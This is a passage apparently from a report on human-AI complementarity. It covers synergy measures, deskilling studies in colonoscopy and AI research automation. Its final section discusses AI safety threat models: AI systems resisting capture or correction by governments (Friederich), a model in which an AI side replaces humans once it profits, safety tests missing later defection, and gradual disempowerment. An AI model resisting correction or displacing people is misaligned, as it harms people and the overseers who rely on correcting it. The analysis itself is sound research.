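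Riedl and Weidmann applied the model to 667 participants who solved reasoning problems alone and with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, the same language models as in *ChatBench*. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. They call these gains synergy, but the comparison is with people working alone, so the gains are augmentation in the sense used here. People with high ability performed best overall, and those with lower ability gained the most.

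The two abilities were distinct. A model with separate values for θ and κ predicted answers better than a model with a single ability, by about five times the standard error. People who were better at reasoning about what others know and think, which psychologists call theory of mind, did better with the AI but no better alone. Moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking also affected the quality of the AI's replies, probably because someone who considers what the AI has not seen will supply the missing information. Participants in *ChatBench* often failed to supply it.

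This is a correlation, however. Riedl and Rosas note that they measured theory of mind but did not manipulate it, so nobody yet knows whether teaching people to take the AI's perspective would improve their results. They also report that someone at zero on the theory-of-mind scale would get no benefit from the AI, but the interval around their estimate of −0.07 runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a considerable benefit is still possible.

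Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. This matters less for estimating the abilities of the 667 people in Riedl and Weidmann's study than for estimating the abilities of AI systems, of which the study had only two.

### Information that neither party has alone

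A joint gain can arise because two parties know different things, or because what they know becomes useful only in combination. Information decomposition is a mathematical method for telling these apart. It measures, in bits, how much two sources reveal about a target. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The total has four parts:

total information = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

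Either source alone can provide redundant information. Only one of them can provide unique information. Synergistic information is available only from the two together.

The standard example is the exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose all four rows are equally likely. Knowing only A leaves both outputs equally likely, so A alone provides 0 bits about the output, and the same is true of B. Knowing both inputs determines the output, which provides 1 bit. The whole bit is synergistic because none of it is redundant or unique. The same is true in the earlier example, where two people each see one coin and must say whether the coins match.

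Most cases are less clear-cut. Researchers can measure what A provides, what B provides and what both provide together, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. They also need a definition of redundancy, and different definitions give different results. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B each provide. For an "and" rule, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, this gives 0.50 bits of synergy. Another measure, which Riedl and Rosas work through step by step, gives 0.31 bits for the same "and" rule.

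Synergy in information can occur without synergy in performance, and vice versa. If the two people with the coins never talk, their observations still contain one bit of synergistic information about whether the coins match, but each person can only guess, so their performance synergy is zero.

Suppose a lock has a two-digit code, and a person knows one digit and an AI knows the other. Each alone can open the lock on the first try one time in ten, and together they always can. Performance synergy is 90 percentage points, although each digit is unique information that its holder has with or without the partner. A measure that counts the digits as unique gives zero synergistic information. The "smaller of the two" rule gives 3.3 bits because it wrongly counts two unrelated digits as redundant, and any overestimate of redundancy raises the estimate of synergy by the same amount.

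A manager who wants better decisions therefore needs the performance measure. Information decomposition is more useful for explaining a gain, or for finding an opportunity the parties missed because they never combined what they knew.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these ideas to groups of ten language-model agents with no humans. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's numbers and didn't know how many others there were. After each round, the group learned only whether its total was too high or too low.

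Agents that all behave alike do badly at this. If ten agents each add 5 after hearing "too low", the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot, in which case they all subtract. The group does better if some members hold steady while others adjust.

One set of groups received plain instructions. In a second set, each agent also had a persona with an occupation, personality traits and values. In the third set, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

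Riedl tested for emergence by comparing the group with its members:

emergence score = what the group's current error reveals about its next error − the sum of what each agent's current guess reveals about it

A score above zero means that the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members' separate guesses do. A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum counts any overlap between agents several times. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources, so Riedl also calculated synergy for every pair of agents and took the median. He compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data because small samples make synergy look larger than it is.

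Both measures were clearly above zero. The personas made agents differ in consistent ways, with some regularly guessing lower than others. The guesses of three agents taken together were informative about how close the group would come to the target only when agents were told to think about the other agents. Neither redundancy nor synergy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl interprets this as a shared aim combined with different roles.

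Riedl says that he did not test whether a group outperforms a single agent. A lone player could halve the remaining range after each guess without having to coordinate with anyone. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. The experiments therefore provide evidence of synergy in information, but not of synergy in performance. Whether people and AI agents would coordinate in the same way is an open question.

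### Whether human-AI gains are emergent

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. People now use "synergy" and "emergence" for interactions inside a language model, gains from groups of agents and human-AI pairs, often without defining the terms, so others can't compare or dispute the claims. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to state what they counted as the parts, which outcome they chose, how they measured redundancy and what they compared the result with, and to show whether other reasonable choices would change the result.

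They then use Riedl and Weidmann's results to argue, by elimination, that human-AI pairs pass this test:

- People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so the gain was not just the AI's unique information.
- The gain went beyond what people achieved alone and depended on a separate ability, so it was not just the person's unique information.
- On the hardest questions neither party knew much alone, so little of the information could be redundant.

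Whatever remains must be synergistic. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that item response theory does not measure information, but they report that a formal decomposition of the same study also showed synergy above zero.

An AI's failure to solve a problem alone is limited evidence of joint capability, because the result depends on how the researchers ran the AI. Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o alone got right less than 10% of the time but that people using it answered correctly. In 49% of those conversations, GPT-4o did provide the right answer. The person's wording may have made the difference, but a better standard prompt or a few more attempts might have done the same. An AI that reaches a wrong answer may also give the person most of the correct reasoning, which a right-or-wrong score does not record.

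Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when the AI prompts a person to use knowledge they already had but had not expressed. By that definition, a chatbot that only replied "go on" could produce synergy by getting people to explain a problem to it. That would be a real benefit, but a patient colleague or a blank notepad might provide it just as well. Only a replacement test can show whether the AI's contribution mattered.

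### Whether a pair is a new cognitive entity

Some philosophers make the broader claim that a person and a machine can form a single thinking system. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. A few years earlier, Edwin Hutchins had described navigation on a naval ship as thinking that the crew and their instruments did together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* draws on this tradition to justify assessing a human and an AI as one process.

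The evidence here is a thought experiment and close observation of people at work. It gives good reason to study the pair as a unit, since much of what matters happens between the parties, but it does not compare joint performance with solo performance. Otto and his notebook may find the museum no more reliably than someone who remembers the way. Conversely, the average of the hospital's two demand forecasts was more accurate than either forecast, though the forecasters never interacted. A pair could therefore have synergy without being one thinking system, or the reverse.

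Synergistic information does not establish a new mind either, since even a simple electronic circuit that computes exclusive-or has it. In Riedl and Weidmann's study, gains seemed to come from a stable skill each person applied across questions, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that only the human was adapting. That looks more like a person using a tool well than like two parties merging.

Better evidence would be a capability that belongs to a particular pair. If Ana and her AI did well together, and both did worse for a long time with equally able new partners, the pair would have had something that neither member brought to it. The capability would instead depend on the roles and the skills of whoever filled them if equally able replacements did just as well. Detecting a pair-specific capability requires each person to work with several AI partners because, as Riedl and Rosas note, a study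 with only one partner cannot separate out such effects.

### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI usually cannot check it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* asks when someone in that position has good reason to accept the answer. It relies on computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in accepting an answer if it comes from a reliable process, one that usually gives adequate results for that kind of case. A record of synergy is one sign of reliability because it suggests that the answers would have been worse if either party had acted alone. The paper calls synergy "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that synergy is evidence that a process is reliable but is not what makes it reliable.

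Synergy, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process. A person who always accepts the answers of an AI that never makes mistakes is part of a reliable process, even though the pair cannot outperform the AI. A careless person and a poor AI can do slightly better together than alone and still be unreliable. The paper therefore looks for other signs of reliability, such as whether the AI predicts the right thing, whether tests cover the conditions of actual use, whether users are trained, and whether somebody monitors errors and is accountable for them.

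One of its examples is a forensic examiner who uses software to compare a voice on a robbery recording with a suspect's. She and the software usually agree, so the pair is only slightly more accurate than the better of the two. Every extra check takes scarce time, needs documentation that will stand up in court and can delay a hearing. The laboratory is reliable mainly because it uses the software only under validated conditions, tests its examiners and has colleagues review the work. Pursuing more synergy could make the laboratory worse at its job.

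Another example is a mathematics student who uses a free chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks for intermediate steps and checks them against his textbook, and the chatbot sometimes catches his errors. Their record of joint gains gives a classmate only a weak reason to trust the homework they produce, because nobody has validated the chatbot for the task and no institution takes responsibility for it.

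On this view, regulators should not require synergy, because institutions would then aim to pass a single comparison and might neglect monitoring, training and everything else that keeps a process reliable. This warning is sound, but the weight of each sign depends on the setting under this account, and there is no rule for weighing a measured gain of 5 points against, say, a missing audit. Two careful assessors could therefore look at the same hospital's evidence and disagree about whether a patient should trust the result.

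## Keeping the joint gain as people and models change

A human-AI pair that shows synergy this year may not show it next year. The person may gain or lose skill, people who use the same AI may start to have the same ideas, and the developer may release a better model.

Heydari has developed a framework for this problem, which he calls adaptive complementarity. He separates what a designer can set, such as who sees an AI's suggestion and when, from the state that past work has produced, such as people's skills and habits. Settings often change faster than states. A hospital can switch off an AI in an afternoon, but that does not bring back a skill its doctors have lost. A designer who compares two arrangements therefore has to count what each leaves behind:

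choose the new arrangement if immediate gain + γ × gain in future value > cost of switching

As in assistance games, γ makes later results count for less. Suppose trainees write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. The time this takes lowers the result by 2 points now, but their extra skill will add 5 points later. With γ at 0.9, the total is −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 points, so the change is worthwhile if switching reduces the total by less than 2.5 points.

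Heydari also distinguishes three claims that each need their own evidence. An arrangement may change people's skills, that change may alter which arrangement is best, and tracking the change may be worthwhile. Most research on skill has tested only the first claim.

### How a falling baseline hides a decline

Heydari points out that a pair can seem to improve because the person it is compared with is getting worse. The scores in this table are Heydari's.

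| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI | 90 | 85 |
| Human alone | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 10 | 15 |
| Synergy | 10 | 10 |

The pair's score has fallen by 5 points, yet augmentation has risen by half because the unaided person's score has fallen by 10. A manager who tracked only augmentation would report progress. Tracking synergy would also miss the decline, because the AI becomes the better single party once the person falls below 75, and synergy stays the same.

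Synergy can also fall because a baseline rises. If a new model scored 92 alone and raised the pair's score from 85 to 91, synergy would fall from 10 to minus 1 even though the pair had improved. Reports therefore have to give the person's, the model's and the pair's scores separately, next to any difference between them.

Testing people without the AI shows what they can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. A doctor whose unaided score stays at 80 might have reached 85 with more practice. Detecting that missed improvement requires a comparison group that works without the AI over the same period.

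### Deciding what people should review

People rarely have time to check everything an AI produces, and each check may teach them something or help to improve the AI. Heydari simulates an organisation in which every case needs three correct assessments, for example technical, resource and compliance assessments. An AI makes each assessment, and each AI has its own specialist. Four cases arrive in each of 30 periods, but the specialists have time for only one review per period.

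At the start, each AI is right 60% of the time, so all three are right in 21.6% of cases. A specialist initially corrects 40% of the wrong assessments they review. Each review has a 25% chance of raising that specialist's correction rate, first to 65% and then to 90%. Each successful correction has an 80% chance of raising the AI's accuracy, first to 75% and then to 90%.

The first review turns a failed case into a successful one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.058, and uses specialist time that could have completed 0.083 of a case. An organisation that looked only at immediate results would therefore review nothing. But if all three AIs reach 90%, the share of successful cases rises to 72.9%.

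Heydari calculated the best possible policy exactly, then looked for a simple rule that came close to it:

- Review the assessment whose AI is currently least accurate.
- If there is a tie, choose the specialist who is best at correcting errors.
- Stop when every AI has reached its highest level. In the last period, review only if the immediate benefit exceeds the cost.

The rule produced 29.15 completed cases, after a deduction for reviews and with later cases counted slightly less. The best schedule fixed in advance produced 26.62, and reviewing the three assessments in rotation produced 26.60. The rule achieved 99.998% of the exact solution's gain over the fixed schedule. The tie-break helps because each review by a specialist who corrects 90% of errors has a 29% chance of improving an AI that is 60% accurate, compared with 13% for a specialist who corrects 40%.

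The exact solution's advantage over choosing reviews at random grew from 11% to 30% when the number of necessary assessments rose from three to five, mostly because the task became harder. When Heydari raised the accuracy of each assessment to compensate, the advantage stayed at about 11%.

This is a simulation in which the organisation knows everyone's accuracy and nobody forgets anything. It compares ways of assigning reviews, so it does not measure synergy. The advantage of responding to progress also depended on the AIs learning, and almost disappeared when only the specialists could learn.

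The rule also leads the specialists to stop reviewing. Once every AI is 90% accurate, even a review by the best specialist gains only 0.073 of a case, which is less than its cost. Reviewing is worthwhile in this model mainly because it makes later reviews unnecessary. If specialists lost skill after they stopped, or if new kinds of case made the AIs less accurate, stopping would do harm that the model leaves out.

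### Whether people lose skill

Students can learn less when an AI does their practice for them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning.

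During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks and notes, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, so its users scored close to the textbook group despite much higher practice grades. These students were still learning the material, so the experiment is evidence of reduced learning, not of experts losing a skill they already had.

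Evidence about experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate was 28.4% across 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and 22.4% across the 648 examinations they did without it in the following three months.

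The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change. Zhou warns that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes or existing trends could explain a before-and-after difference. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

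A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting change in the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
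|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The apparent gain of 4.4 points among inexperienced doctors almost vanished once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

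The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Doctors might become less attentive while they use AI for some patients, then recover once it is removed. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that includes a fall of about 5 points, close to the 6-point fall in Poland. Training may matter as well. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

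Short experiments outside medicine mostly find weaker performance after AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did arithmetic or reading tasks for 10 to 15 minutes. Those who had an AI and then lost it performed worse and gave up more often than those who never had one. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who find the puzzles hard may ask more often, so the help may not have caused the poorer results.

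*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to an AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found neither a later loss nor any lasting learning, and it concludes that such experiments do not by themselves show a lasting loss of skill. There is fairly strong evidence that AI can reduce learning in the short term, but the evidence that it erodes established expertise comes largely from the Polish study.

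### Being able to check and bothering to check

A person may also stop contributing without losing any skill. Suppose checking a report takes one minute and catching an error saves 20 minutes. If an AI makes 10 errors in 100 reports, checking every report takes 100 minutes and saves up to 200. If a better model makes only one error, the same checking saves at most 20 minutes. People may then reasonably check less, although they could still find the error.

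Heydari distinguishes failing to check, despite being able to, from losing the skill for lack of practice, because the remedies differ. Clearer responsibility or a reward for finding errors may help someone who can check but doesn't, while someone who no longer can needs practice or retraining. To tell whether effort or skill is the problem, a manager can plant known errors in ordinary work, then test the same people when they have time and a strong reason to look. If they find the errors only in the test, effort is the more likely problem, though fatigue or a different mix of cases could produce the same result.

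A person's average skill can also stay the same while its value to the pair changes, because that value depends on how many of the AI's errors the person can correct. In Heydari's example, two histories of learning both leave people 68% accurate but good at different cases, so the best workflow differs between them. A yearly accuracy test would not show this difference.

### When better ideas become more alike

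AI help can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. Heydari cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which writers who used AI suggestions produced stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. This benefits a publisher who wants one good story, but may not benefit one who wants a varied collection.

When people use AI to solve problems, the group can lose more from searching in the same way than it gains from each person's improvement. Suppose ten researchers search independently, each with a 20% chance of finding a workable approach. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If an AI raises each person's chance to 30% but leads them all to try the same approach, they succeed or fail together, and the group's chance falls to 30%. Each researcher would still correctly report that the AI had helped. Real overlap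 is rarely this complete.

This can happen even when people do not talk to one another, since they may all consult the same model. In another study Heydari cites, designers who saw AI-generated examples were more likely to fixate on them. These experiments measured work done with the AI. It is still unknown whether people's ideas stay alike once they no longer have the AI.

A team can protect variety by having people write down their own ideas before they see the AI's, giving them different source material, and waiting longer to share results. Heydari shows that when team members become more alike in expertise, they need greater differences in what they see to keep their searches as independent as before. Similarity is not always a problem, since people may agree because the evidence supports one answer. A fall in variety matters most while important questions remain open.

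### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess offers a longer record of people working with improving machines. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov explains in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

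In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the machines and concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong computer. Many people have used the story to argue that humans with AI will outperform AI alone.

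The result held for the chess programs of 2005. Programs have since become far stronger than any human, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) treats their superiority over the best players as settled. A human partner may still be useful, because a weaker partner can correct a stronger one's errors. But the person has to recognise rare mistakes by a program that usually calculates further ahead, and this situation leads to the dominance trap.

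Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, comes closest to a continuing test of whether people can improve on chess programs. Its main international federation allows computer help, and games between leading players now nearly always end in draws. If correct play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a person has almost no room to improve on a program that already draws. Chess therefore no longer supports the claim that the human contribution lasts, but nobody can say whether it has reached zero, because there seems to be no recent controlled match between programs alone and the same programs with human partners.

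### The human part of AI research

Research differs from chess in that somebody has to choose the question and judge whether the answer is good. Companies that build AI now use it for much of their own research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) says its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

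OpenAI (September 2026) says in *Research acceleration* that it has built an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

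Neither company's figures establish synergy, because they don't show whether a supervisor improved an AI-led project or merely approved it, or whether a person who intervened rescued a task or only sped it up. To find out, the companies would have to run comparable projects with and without the human contribution and have independent reviewers judge the results.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) provide an outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach. Still, the study suggests that doing the technical work and producing research that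 experts accept are different abilities.

King describes a similar division. He thinks human scientists remain better at, for example, tacit experimental understanding and telling important questions from merely tractable ones. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. King also expects AI to automate more and more of science. If Anthropic's figure is even roughly right, a division of research work that suited February 2026 could have been out of date by August.

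### A maintenance routine

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published advice that other fields could adapt. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues recommend monitoring the main measures of quality before, during and after introducing an AI. They suggest that hospitals might need a period without the AI to see how it affects doctors' abilities, and that they consider withdrawing an AI that does harm. This advice is based on expert consensus because there were too few prospective studies to grade.

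For a human-AI pair, the checks should cover:

- the scores of the pair, the person alone and the AI alone, each reported separately
- the number of cases that only the person, only the AI, both or neither gets right
- the share of planted errors that people find, in ordinary work and in a test
- the variety of the group's output, where variety matters
- the time and money that the human contribution costs

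No study establishes how often to retest the people, the AI and the pair. A reasonable starting point is to run the AI alone on stored cases whenever the model or its instructions change, and to retest the pair before relying on the new version. In the Polish study, unaided performance fell within three months, so testing people without AI every quarter would be sensible where a loss of skill could do harm. Some of the cases should be new each time, because people may remember old ones and the model's training data may include them.

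Small samples limit what these tests can detect. If a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of examinations, a comparison of 100 examinations before the AI with 100 after has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a fall of 6 points could be chance. In the Norwegian trial, one experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, with more than 200 examinations in each phase, and even that could be chance. A hospital could pool results across doctors, or give everyone the same recorded examinations with known answers.

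Testing takes time, but it also gives people practice. An office could have people handle a random sample of routine cases without AI, which would measure their skill and help maintain it. Where this would deny patients useful help, it is better to test people on stored cases.

The organisation should decide beforehand how large a change will prompt action, and repeat any surprising result before acting on it. The responses in the table are suggestions based on the reasoning above, and no trial has tested them as a set.

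| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The person alone gets worse, and the pair does too | Restore practice without AI, and have people answer before they see its advice |
| People find planted errors in tests but miss them at work | Change workload, responsibility or rewards before paying for retraining |
| The AI alone beats the pair, but people are still better on a recognisable kind of case | Send people those cases and let the AI handle the rest |
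| Output becomes more alike while important questions remain open | Collect people's own ideas first, and vary what the AI shows them |
| The person alone beats the pair | Withdraw or replace the AI |
| The AI alone repeatedly beats the pair on every important measure, and no group of cases is an exception | End the combination, unless law or safety requires a person |

A person can keep their skill after an organisation stops combining their work with the AI's. Suppose an AI scores 92 alone and 91 with a person, and is out of service on 2% of days. On those days, a person who has kept in practice scores 80, while one who is out of practice scores 60. Keeping the skill adds 0.4 points on average (2% of 20), but preserving it by involving the person in every decision lowers the average by nearly 1 point. Regular drills on stored cases might preserve the skill with a smaller loss. If a failure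 on those days could kill someone, average scores would be the wrong guide, and the organisation might reasonably pay for much more practice.

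## Mutual dependence as a safeguard

Some people who write about AI safety want AI systems to go on needing people, because they expect this need to protect people as AI grows more capable. Three different arguments support that hope:

- The preservation argument: an AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and cooperate with them.
- The participation argument: governments, companies and other institutions respond to people because they need people's work and consent.
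- The information argument: people supply information that AI systems need and cannot get from anything else.

Each argument can fail while the others hold. For example, a government could stop needing its citizens' taxes while AI systems still needed technicians to repair their power supply.

The arguments also differ in whether they concern human survival or human agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two, with agency meaning people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. People could stay numerous and prosperous but lose that ability permanently. For example, an AI that needs a few thousand technicians has a reason to keep them alive, but that need doesn't give it a reason to let anyone vote.

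### Friederich's case for symbiosis

The philosopher Simon Friederich (2023) argues in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that people should live with artificial general intelligence (AGI) as partners instead of operating it as a tool. AGI would surpass people in almost every kind of thinking.

Friederich's main worry is how people would use such a system. Many researchers aim for "intent alignment", in which an AI tries to do whatever its operators want. Friederich thinks this would give the operators enough power to win any war or set up a permanent dictatorship. Laws could limit who uses the AI and for what, but he compares an AI aligned with a political leader to a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law. Even benevolent operators could change or hand over control to people who were not benevolent.

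He therefore proposes AI systems that would have some goals of their own, resist capture by any individual, and support human welfare and rights. In return, people would broadly satisfy the systems' goals. He bases the idea on institutions such as constitutional courts and universities with academic freedom, which follow their own rules whoever is in power.

Friederich says little about why such an AI could not satisfy its goals without people, but his examples suggest that some of its goals would be about how people live. He imagines that it might prefer people to live in big cities or to avoid them, or might like certain kinds of art. An AI with a goal about how people live cannot achieve it with robots, so better machines would not end this kind of dependence.

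However, this dependence is safe only if the AI's goal is safe. An AI whose goal was for people to live in cities might force them to move there. Friederich assumes that people would freely go along with the AI's preferences, and he accepts that goals at odds with human welfare would be catastrophic. Developers would therefore have to give the AI goals that are compatible with human freedom, which is already a large part of the AI safety problem.

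An AI that can resist a would-be dictator can also resist an elected government that wants to correct it, so it would have to tell the two apart reliably. Friederich presents his proposal as tentative, and he has since written that AGI development may have to slow down radically for this kind of transition to go well.

### When replacing people pays

A simpler form of the preservation argument relies on people's work being useful to the AI. A small model with invented numbers shows how much protection this gives.

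Suppose that people and an AI together produce J in each period, and that the AI side (the AI itself or whoever owns it) receives a share s. The AI side could instead pay a cost K once to replace people, and then produce A in each period alone. The discount factor d works like γ in the earlier formulas. Then

value of staying = sJ / (1 − d)

value of leaving = A / (1 − d) − K

The AI side does at least as well by staying if

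sJ ≥ A − K(1 − d)

In the table, J is 100. Unless the row gives another value, s is 0.5, K is 100 and d is 0.9.

| Case | Staying: sJ | Leaving: A − K(1 − d) | Better for the AI side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 55 | 50 | 45 | Stay |
| A is 70 | 50 | 60 | Leave |
| A is 70 and s rises to 0.65 | 65 | 60 | Stay |
| A is 55 and K falls to 20 | 50 | 53 | Leave |
| A is 55 and d rises to 0.99 | 50 | 54 | Leave |

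When A is 70, total output falls from 100 to 70 if the AI side leaves. The AI side still prefers to leave because it would keep all of the 70 but only a share of the 100. Synergy is therefore not enough to secure cooperation, which also depends on how the gains are divided and the cost of replacing people.

People could persuade the AI side to stay by accepting a smaller share. The most they can keep is J − A + K(1 − d), which is 40 when A is 70 and 15 when A is 95. If people need 20 to live on, cooperation no longer gives them enough once A rises above 90, even though their work still adds to output.

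In the last two rows, the AI side leaves even though A has not changed. Cheaper robots could lower K. With a higher d, the AI side gives more weight to the future, so a single payment matters less compared with the income that follows. In this model, an AI that plans further ahead is more likely to replace people.

The model also implies that good behaviour during dependence is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. An AI side that cooperates when A is 55 may leave when A is 70 without any change in its goals. A safety test on an AI that cannot yet replace people would not reveal whether it would leave once it could.

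The model treats the AI side as a single party that cares only about its own income. An AI that valued people for their own sake might stay even if it lost income by doing so. The model also leaves out people's resistance, which would raise K. But a company usually replaces people one job at a time, so it may never face the whole cost at once.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023) argues in her blog post *We don't trade with ants* that it is misleading to compare people's relationship to AI with ants' relationship to people. Sceptics often use this comparison to object that a sufficiently capable AI would need nothing from people, just as people do not trade with ants.

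Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing pipes, guarding crops against other insects and cleaning the outsides of tall buildings. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day. People can't get most of these services by force, since killing the ants yields only dirt and crumbs. Grace thinks the obstacle to trade is that people cannot tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, whereas an AI could tell people what it wants.

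A commenter on the post listed four conditions for people to trade with ants. People would have to be able to communicate with the ants easily, and the ants would have to keep their bargains and be able to do useful jobs reliably. People would also have to be unable to build anything that does the same jobs with fewer resources, including a breed of ant that eats less. The commenter expected this last condition to fail between people and a superintelligent AI.

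A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle in economics that a party can gain from trade even with someone who is worse at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him because her hours are limited. But an AI can get more hours of work by running extra copies of itself. If a copy can do a day's typing for $2 of electricity, the AI side has no reason to pay a person more than $2 for the same work. Trade might still be possible at that price, but the person could not live on $2 a day.

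Commenters also argued that if even one person in a hundred would sabotage the work, the AI side would have to guard against everyone, which would make human help less valuable.

Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, but replies that this may happen well after they become powerful, so people could remain useful in niches for a while. At present, AI systems rely on people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres. An AI that destroyed its human workforce today would soon stop running. This gives people some protection, but nobody knows for how long. In the model, the protection can also end before people become useless, because the AI side only has to do better alone than with its share.

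### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. It is the main source for the participation argument.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with human interests explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot work without people. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them. A government that needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army cannot ignore them entirely, even if it holds no elections. As AI takes over this work, the implicit pressure weakens.

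Nobody has to intend this result. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can lower its prices, and a rival that keeps its staff may lose customers. States face similar pressure from one another. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in another. People who earn less have less political influence, for example, and then find it harder to protect their income.

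*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners, and raises this problem as an objection to its own proposal. It replies that governments can redistribute the gains from automation, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

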